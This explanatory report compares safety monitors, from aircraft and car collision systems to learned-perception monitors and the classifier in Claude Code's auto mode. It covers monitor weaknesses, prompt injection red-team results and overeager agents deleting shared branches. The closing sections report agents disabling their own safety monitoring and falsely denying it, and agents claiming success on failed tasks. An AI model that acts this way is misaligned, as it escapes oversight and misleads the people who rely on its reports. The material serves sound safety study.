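| Cost of a false intervention | violent pull-up, disrupted mission | departure from the assigned altitude | possible collision from behind |
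| Can the operator override it? | yes, and can switch it off | yes, by not following the instruction | no ordinary off switch |

The times are measured from different reference points, but the main difference between them is real. TCAS II relies on a pilot to respond, so it has to act much earlier, which is largely why it gives unneeded alerts. A false intervention by Auto GCAS or AEB is more abrupt, and the operator has almost no time to check whether it is justified.

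A false alarm does the least harm with TCAS II, provided the crew has room to maneuver. A crew that climbs unnecessarily disrupts the controller's plan but can usually return to its altitude within about a minute. The harm from false braking depends on how closely the car behind is following, which AEB may not measure.

An override is valuable when the monitor is wrong, as the crew of Flight 72 found when they had none, but it also lets people overrule a monitor that is right. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The coordinated manoeuvre only works if both crews follow it. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow a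 TCAS instruction, called a resolution advisory, even when a controller tells them otherwise.

FMVSS 127 lets manufacturers provide an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB) only in police vehicles. AEB may also deactivate in a few situations, such as towing, but it must normally come back on each time the driver starts the car. The US Air Force instead let its pilots turn off their monitor and worked to give them no reason to do so. Regulators who remove the switch lose useful feedback, because drivers who dislike the system can no longer show it by turning it off.

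## How is a threshold set when the hazard boundary has to be learned from data?

Auto GCAS, TCAS II and automatic emergency braking all compare a time or a distance with a limit. Many robots and cars now rely on a neural network to interpret camera images, and a monitor that guards against the network's mistakes often has no such quantity to check.

Ferreira and colleagues explain the problem by comparing a laser scanner with a camera. The scanner measures the distance to an obstacle, so engineers can turn "the robot must not collide with a person" into a rule about distance and braking. But a laser scanner alone cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be of little use. A camera image contains enough information to tell them apart, but it consists of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and engineers cannot express "there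 is a pedestrian in the way" as a limit on pixel brightness.

The network's own confidence score is a poor substitute, because a network can give a wrong answer a very high score. Some monitors instead look for images unlike those the network was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues object that unfamiliar images are not always dangerous, and that the network also makes mistakes on familiar ones.

The same mistake can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement usually drives past without incident, but if the pedestrian is in the road, the car may hit them. The hazard boundary therefore depends on both the situation and the network's output, and engineers have to find it from simulations or recorded examples.

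### Searching simulations for the boundary

Sharifi, Shin and colleagues developed a search method called MLCSHE in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023). They tested it on Pylot, an open-source self-driving program, in the CARLA driving simulator. The learned component was the network that detects obstacles, and the safety invariant required the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

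Each simulation combines a driving scenario with a sequence of network outputs. The scenario sets conditions such as the road, the weather, the time of day and the number of pedestrians. The outputs are obstacles that the network supposedly detects, each with a label, a position in the image, and a time when it appears and disappears. MLCSHE generates these outputs instead of running a real network, so it can explore mistakes that the current network has not yet made, and the results remain useful after engineers retrain the network.

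CARLA moves pedestrians at random, so almost identical simulations can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues therefore call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of its simulations, such as 5 per cent, break the invariant. MLCSHE estimates how close a simulation is to the edge of such a region by counting the violations among similar simulations and calculating a confidence interval for the true share of violations. The estimated distance is the largest gap between 5 per cent and any point in this interval. For example, an interval from 5 to 15 per cent gives a distance of 10 percentage points, and one from 40 to 60 per cent gives a distance of 55.

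This measure also penalises regions with little data. If 1 of 20 similar simulations breaks the invariant, the interval runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. If 10 of 200 do, it narrows to about 3 to 9 per cent. At around five minutes each, 200 simulations take almost 17 hours.

MLCSHE saves time by evolving two populations, one of scenarios and one of output sequences. It pairs members of each, simulates the pairs and favours those closest to the hazard boundary. It then mixes and randomly alters the best members to create the next generation. With the same number of simulations, it found a significantly larger number of distinct points near the boundary than random search or a standard genetic algorithm.

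The search takes place before the car is in use, so it has no warning time or false alarm rate. Engineers still have to build a monitor from the results and decide how early it should intervene. The results give limited help with the timing, because MLCSHE labels a whole simulation unsafe if the car gets too close at any moment, and the label does not show when the danger became foreseeable.

### Forecasting a safety metric

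A second method keeps a simple limit and predicts when the system will cross it. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway's centreline. The aircraft had to stay within 5 metres of the line and point within 5 degrees of its direction. Another test used a simulated car that had to stay within 5 metres of the centre of its track.

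Every second, the monitor uses the aircraft's recent distances from the centreline, the network's recent outputs and fixed conditions such as cloud cover to forecast a range of possible distances for each of the next three seconds. The researchers chose three seconds as the least time a person needs to take over. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line, and the forecast for three seconds ahead has a median of 4.4 metres and a 99.5th percentile of 5.2 metres. A monitor that used the 99.5th percentile would warn, but one that used the median would not.

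The best of the four forecasting models they compared gave these results, averaged over 30 training runs:

| Test | Forecast used | Violations predicted | False alarms | Share of warnings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | median | 98.5% | 348 | 99.3% |
| Aircraft position | 99.5th percentile | over 99.9% | 4,026 | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading | median | 61.8% | 345 | 80.4% |
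| Aircraft heading | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 4,809 | 30.8% |
| Car position | median | 62.7% | 13 | 88.0% |
| Car position | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 97 | 60.5% |

The last column depends partly on how common violations are, so it is not a false alarm rate. Position and heading produced similar numbers of false alarms, but heading violations were much rarer, so false alarms made up more than two-thirds of the heading warnings.

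The position result probably overstates how well the models predict violations. In many simulations, the network placed the centreline more than 5 metres to one side of its true position, and the aircraft kept following this imaginary line. The test counts every moment with a violation in the next three seconds, including the easily predicted moments when the aircraft is already over the limit. The researchers also trained the models on the earlier part of each run and tested them on the last part, so the conditions in every test were already in the training data.

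Forecasting 12 seconds ahead was harder than forecasting three, and the best overall score was lower. The best model needed only about 2 milliseconds per forecast, so computing time was not an obstacle. But the monitor needs an independent measurement of the true distance, from GPS for example, because its inputs include past distances.

### Training a monitor on labelled failures

Sometimes there is no independent measurement to check a reading against. A car that reads a speed limit sign, for example, has no second source for confirming that it read the sign correctly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to recognise the conditions in which a sign-reading network becomes unreliable.

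They started with 4,110 images of German speed limit signs, which the network read with 98 per cent accuracy. They then added haze and blur, each at five levels including none. This gave 25 versions of the whole set, or 102,750 images. They ran the network on each version and labelled every image in it by the network's accuracy on that version:

| Network's accuracy | Versions | What the car should do |
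|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | drive normally |
| From 40% to 70% | 7 | limit its speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | hand over or stop |

A second network learned to predict these labels from the images alone. It predicted the correct label for 92 per cent of test images. Always predicting "drive normally" would have been correct for 60 per cent, because 15 of the 25 versions have that label.

The 92 per cent figure combines missed detections and false alarms, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a threshold. The monitor also evaluates the current image and gives no advance warning of a particular mistake. A car could get early warning only if visibility worsened gradually, for example as it drove into fog.

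Another weakness is that the labels describe the network's average accuracy in some conditions, not whether it read a particular sign correctly. In a version with 75 per cent accuracy, the network misreads a quarter of the signs, yet the correct label for all of them is "drive normally". The 70 and 40 per cent limits were only examples, and engineers would have to derive the limits for a real car from the harm that a misread sign can cause.

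### Using past cases to bound the miss rate

These monitors all produce a score, and the designer has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an intervention. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases and limits how often the monitor will miss a danger.

Suppose engineers have recorded 99 dangerous cases and the monitor's danger score for each. They set the monitor to alert whenever the score is at or above the fifth-lowest recorded score. If a new dangerous case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The monitor misses the new case only if its score is among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent.

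This argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, or even predict danger well. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used the method to warn drivers. A prediction program estimated where other road users would go, and the score was based on how close they would come. A case counted as dangerous if another road user actually came closer than a set limit.

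The miss rate stayed within the promised bound in recordings from Boston and Singapore, even with only 50 to 70 dangerous cases to set the threshold. Fewer than 1 per cent of harmless cases caused an alert. The warning came as far ahead as the prediction program could forecast, because conformal prediction sets the threshold but doesn't extend the forecast.

In a second experiment, the monitor had to warn when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. Lowering the target miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent raised false alarms from 4 to 11 per cent of successful grasps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the monitor still met its target miss rate, but it gave false alarms for 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore not evidence that a monitor is useful.

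### Where the guarantee runs out

The method needs more recorded dangerous cases to guarantee a lower miss rate. With nine, even a threshold at the lowest recorded score cannot guarantee a miss rate below 10 per cent. For 5 per cent, engineers need at least 19, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 kept false alarms low. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand would take 999 cases, and with fewer the monitor would have to alert all the time.

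The 5 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that engineers might have collected. A set with unusually few low scores gives a threshold that is too high. About 44 per cent of sets would give a threshold that misses more than 5 per cent of dangers, and about one in 20 would give one that misses more than 9 per cent. The 95/95 criterion for nuclear instruments is stricter because it also requires 95 per cent confidence. To meet it with 99 cases, engineers would have to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

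A more serious problem is that new cases may not resemble the old ones. Suppose engineers recorded all 99 cases in daylight, and the network gives lower danger scores at night. The monitor could then miss 20 per cent of dangerous cases at night because they score below the threshold, and the original calculation would not show this.

An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in one condition, even when the recordings include every condition. If a tenth of dangerous cases happen in rain, a monitor could miss 32 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, and still miss only 5 per cent overall. One of Luo and colleagues' goals for future work is a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining.

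The method needs so few cases that engineers can collect new ones when conditions change. This is reasonable for a gripper that drops boxes, but for cars, someone has to notice the change and then record dozens of dangerous situations while the old threshold is still in use. The bound still holds if dangerous situations become more or less frequent but otherwise stay the same, because the calculation uses only the dangerous cases.

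The guarantee also covers each case separately, so misses may occur in clusters. A single driver who rarely meets danger may not care about this, but the operator of a large fleet might, because the same unusual weather could cause the monitor to fail in many cars on the same day.

### Recent monitors for robots

Robots that learn tasks such as folding clothes or packing boxes from examples can fail in more ways than engineers can record. Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 therefore set the threshold from successful runs, which are easier to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses the highest danger score in each successful run. With 99 runs, a monitor that alerts above the tenth-highest of these scores will interrupt at most 10 per cent of new successful runs.

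This reverses the guarantee, since it limits false alarms but not missed failures. The limit also applies to a whole run, so a robot that completes 200 runs a day could still have 20 false alarms a day.

A single threshold for the whole run can be too high at some moments, because scores may rise and fall during normal work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment, plus an allowance for normal variation. Its monitor is for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

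The guarantee requires a small correction for the number of runs. Suppose engineers have 20 successful runs and set the threshold at the 18th-lowest value, because 90 per cent of 20 is 18. A new successful run then exceeds the threshold with probability 3 in 21, or about 14 per cent, rather than the intended 10. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it describes its false alarm level as approximate.

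Changing conditions weaken these guarantees too. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) presents a monitor for two-armed robots with a guaranteed maximum false alarm rate on data like its calibration runs. According to the paper, the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, where hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their behaviour.

It is also hard to test whether these monitors warn early. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can get a very good detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run, so the paper uses a score that combines accuracy with detection time. But an alarm at the first step still gets full credit if the run later fails, even if there was no sign of trouble yet. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses this by going through recordings frame by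 frame and marking when the robot first clearly goes wrong, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. It also marks the recovery if the robot recovers and finishes the task.

The length of a run can also reveal whether it failed, because failing robots often continue until time runs out, while successful ones stop early. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an experiment in which a counter of the robot's steps perfectly separated failed from successful runs. In the same work, controlling for observation time reduced another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, but a counter that detects a failure only because the run has gone on too long gives no early warning. *EgoOddball* compares monitors over the same period of observation.

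### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even a fair test of detection does not show whether a monitor prevents accidents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures of how a monitor affects the whole system. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose perception never makes mistakes. Availability cost is how much of its work the system loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor.

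One study tested a simulated car that brakes when its camera network detects a pedestrian ahead. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Smoke, sun glare, rain and other effects disturbed the images in a total of 53 simulations. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or objects appeared in implausible places.

They first scored the monitor on how well it detected the network's errors in single images, and then on what happened to the car:

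| | Errors in single images | Accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and gave false alarms on only 6.5 per cent of images. By the second method, 15 per cent of runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but it also cut the car's driving time by 80 per cent.

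The figures differ mainly because one false alarm ends the run. If each image had an independent 6.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the car would stop after about 15 images on average, and a run has 220. The monitor also gets credit for catching errors that would never have caused an accident. The 80 per cent figure is worse than it would be for a real car, because the simulated car could not drive on after a false alarm. A monitor that returned control would reduce availability less, though it would still interrupt the journey often.

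False alarms can also reduce safety. Guérin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. One network proposes landing places, and the monitor rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged by the unsafe places it rejected, but about a third when judged by where the drone landed, because it sometimes rejected the only safe place.

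## How do monitors stop AI agents before a harmful action?

An AI agent does harm by issuing commands, unlike a drone or a car, which does harm by moving and can be monitored by checking where it is heading. An agent is a program built around a language model, and it carries out a task in many steps, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that agents can use software tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents.

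An agent crosses a hazard boundary when it does something that nobody can undo, that destroys something valuable, or that the user never authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the AI company's internal incident log. Agents deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they were trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

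### Why commands have no margin

A robot's speed has to pass through 2 metres per second before it reaches 3, but an agent's commands have no intermediate steps between safe and harmful. The command that deletes a test database may differ by a single word from the one that deletes the customer database. An agent with access to both is always one action away from catastrophe, just as a robot driving fast with its arm folded is one movement away from a hazard. The robot's monitor could lock the arm, but a programming agent could do little if its monitor blocked every command capable of damage, so the monitor has to judge each action before it runs.

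A monitor for an AI agent can take several seconds to decide without making the situation more dangerous, because a command has no effect until it runs, whereas a car keeps moving while its monitor computes. The agent's monitor blocks any action that looks suspicious enough to cross its warning threshold, even if the harm is not certain.

A command is harder to judge when it could be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

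Some monitors rely on written rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement action. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a set limit, the monitor asks the user to confirm it. Rules like this are easy to inspect, but somebody has to think of each hazard in advance, and it is hard to write a condition that detects when an action isn't what the user meant.

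### Approval fatigue

Another solution is to ask the user every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But a user may click "approve" dozens of times before a dangerous command appears, and may have stopped reading by then. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. It resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that the prompts appear whether or not anything looks suspicious.

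Users also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The designers of Auto GCAS had worried about pilots doing the same.

### Which actions auto mode checks

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a monitor. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, though users can choose another mode.

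Two groups of actions are exempt. The first consists of actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, and any specific commands the user has allowed. The second consists of edits to files inside the project folder. If an edit introduces a mistake, the user can find and reverse it with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.

A language model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow or block every other action, including operating system commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that is too broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python program would let the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

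The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, run code from unknown sources, or skip reviews on shared systems. It has to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does, even though writing the file was exempt.

### A cautious stage and a reasoning stage

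The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

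| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced that to about 40. The second stage can only release actions, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

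Suppose one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. Over 100,000 checked actions, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms but adds about 10 misses. By the rule described earlier, it is worth having if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true in ordinary programming but is probably not true in work on a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

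The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had noticed later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the program. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, also warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it knows too little about the user's systems.

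### Why the monitor does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about those actions, because a persuasive explanation could mislead the classifier. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion when the user had not.

Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as web pages, from what the classifier reads. These results may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page or file to take control of the agent. If the classifier never reads the page, the hidden instruction cannot influence it directly. A separate detector scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

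Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's text and the results, it performed worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly requested.

Removing the results takes away information the classifier may need. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

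The monitor therefore has its own inputs and authority to block, but its design is not independent of the agent's. At launch, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could also run the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that monitors built on such models have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise. Rule-based monitors avoid these shared problems but cover few unfamiliar failures.

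### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user to take over. If no user is present, auto mode ends the program.

This makes false alarms less disruptive. Each one usually causes one retry, whereas a single false alarm ended the run for the simulated car that could not drive on. The difference matters because false alarms add up. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. With the first stage alone, the same session would have about 17.

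If errors were independent, the limit of three would rarely stop an agent by chance, since three particular actions in a row would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times. Real errors are related, however, because an agent that needs one harmless command may try several versions of it, and the classifier may block them all for the same reason. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident in a very long session, since 5,000 checked actions would produce 20 false alarms on average.

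In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, but that figure does not show how many blocks were correct. One Gusto engineer still checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

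### People and the monitor compared

Anthropic published a direct comparison in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent:

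| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the monitor to approve each command would have stopped only six more commands than the monitor alone. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

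The study has clear limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial setting where a mistake could not damage their own code. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while auto mode has the most trouble with commands the user might have wanted. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure false alarms.

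These limits probably do not explain the whole gap, since developers five times as careful as the testers would still have caught only 68 per cent. The study is good evidence that people are poor at this kind of repetitive checking, but weaker evidence that auto mode would catch 89 per cent of dangerous commands in real work.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0, for easily reversed harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

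This evidence comes from real work, but it is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If blocked commands made auto mode sessions more likely to be flagged, the flagged auto mode sessions would include more in which nothing bad happened, and auto mode would look safer than it was. A model assigned the grades, and it can make mistakes.

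### Attacks, and monitors from other developers

Ordinary use may not reveal the weak points that an attacker could find in a monitor. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert invented attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more context, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

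Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, ten times each, on its own agents and on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the monitor turned off, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor helps.

The effect of a monitor is clearer in the results for Codex, which has one called Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had unrestricted access and 5.8 per cent of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is less reliable, because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

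Companies that use agents have built monitors too. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, wrote a program that sent each action to a small language model. The program approved the routine 90 per cent and passed the rest to a person. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute added real-time monitoring to its tests after agents took unintended actions against real people during one test.

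### Predicting trouble from past runs

A monitor that considers only the current action can miss a hazard that builds up gradually. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. Auto mode's classifier can consider earlier actions as well as the current one. Other monitors also try to predict how the run will continue.

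*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, bases its monitor on counts of what happened in past runs. Its example is a household agent that may be out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes if it has left the stove on. The monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. It uses the past runs to estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. It adds one to the count of every possible change from one combination to another, so that rare events aren't treated as impossible.

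A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that when the agent is in the kitchen with the stove on, it next turns the stove off 70 per cent of the time, stays 20 per cent of the time and leaves 10 per cent of the time. Once outside, it returns 60 per cent of the time and otherwise stays away too long. Turning the stove off ends the danger. If *k* is the probability of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and *w* is the probability from outside, then

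*k* = 0.2*k* + 0.1*w* and *w* = 0.6*k* + 0.4.

The agent has about a 95 per cent chance of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and about a 57 per cent chance once it leaves. A monitor with a 90 per cent safety threshold would intervene as soon as the agent left, but one with a 50 per cent threshold would never intervene in time.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks. It either stopped the agent or gave it a written warning and let it reconsider:

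| Intervention | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most of the unsafe behaviour, but also most of the work. The warning gave a better balance, with almost as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule and half as many unsafe runs. But like a soft stop, it works only if the agent cooperates.

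In a driving simulator, a monitor that required at least a 30 per cent chance of staying safe raised no false alarms, but its average warning before a violation ranged from 16 seconds to a hundredth of a second, depending on the scenario. Requiring 70 per cent extended the longest warning to 39 seconds, but the monitor then raised an alarm in every safe run. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculated that they would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks to be 95 per cent confident that the estimated risk was within 10 percentage points of the true risk for their chosen model.

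### Later predictive monitors

Lin and colleagues replaced the table of yes-or-no facts with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's actions. It gives each proposed action one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. The thresholds come from the highest scores in safe runs, as with the recent robot monitors.

On test runs similar to its training data, the monitor intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average about 3.6 steps ahead. It gave false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe runs. These percentages would match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe runs, so the test was probably small. The false alarm rate rose to between 10 and 29 per cent on three other collections of runs with the same thresholds.

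The network needs about 25 milliseconds per action. *SafePred* (2026) instead has a language model predict an action's consequences in words, which took 7 to 19 seconds per action in Lin and colleagues' tests. *SafePred* acknowledges that such a monitor is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the safety policy it applies.

Several other monitors predict whether an agent will fail at its task rather than whether it will do harm. *CURA* (2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer. Its monitor detected 42 per cent of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, with false alarms in 6.6 per cent of successful runs. In 64 of 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, so a monitor cannot rely on the agent to report its own failures.

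A weak monitor can also score well. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a strict threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11 per cent of failures. A looser one caught 85 per cent, and 86 per cent of its alarms were correct. But about 84 per cent of all runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) uses readable rules and controls how often they intervene unnecessarily. One example rule intervenes when a run reaches 100 steps or an agent repeats an expensive action. The monitor can then end the run or hand the remaining work to a cheaper model.

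### Does prediction make agents safer?

A correct prediction is useful only if it leads to a better action. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions improved the actions of agents built on four language models. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could request and ignore, or with a monitor that blocked any action it predicted to be dangerous.

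Optional predictions had little consistent effect. Blocking raised all four models' safety scores on office-style computer tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three models completed less of their work. On household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for only one model. With predictions, the computer tasks also used more than six times as much text processing.

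The researchers then gave one agent's monitor deliberately useless predictions. Replacing the real explanations with irrelevant ones raised the safety score by a further 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised the safety score to 90 but cut completion from 82 to 14. An agent that gets little done has few chances to do harm, so a higher safety score is not evidence that the monitor predicted anything correctly. Luo and colleagues' random danger scores had met their target for missed failures in a similar way.

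Predictions were also less reliable further ahead, with several of the models missing many more risks beyond the next action. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as reassurance and proceeded without further checks. For now, the better-supported approach is to check each action just before it runs, when the monitor has the most information and can still prevent the harm.

A monitor's intervention matters as much as its forecast. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, found that the same alarm could be more or less useful depending on which intervention it triggered. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise the total cost of intervening, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention never raised an alarm in the final test.

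### When agents weaken their monitoring

All these monitors work only if the agent leaves them in place and its behaviour gives them something to detect. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened their safety monitoring during routine programming work. One of the agents then falsely denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

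UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

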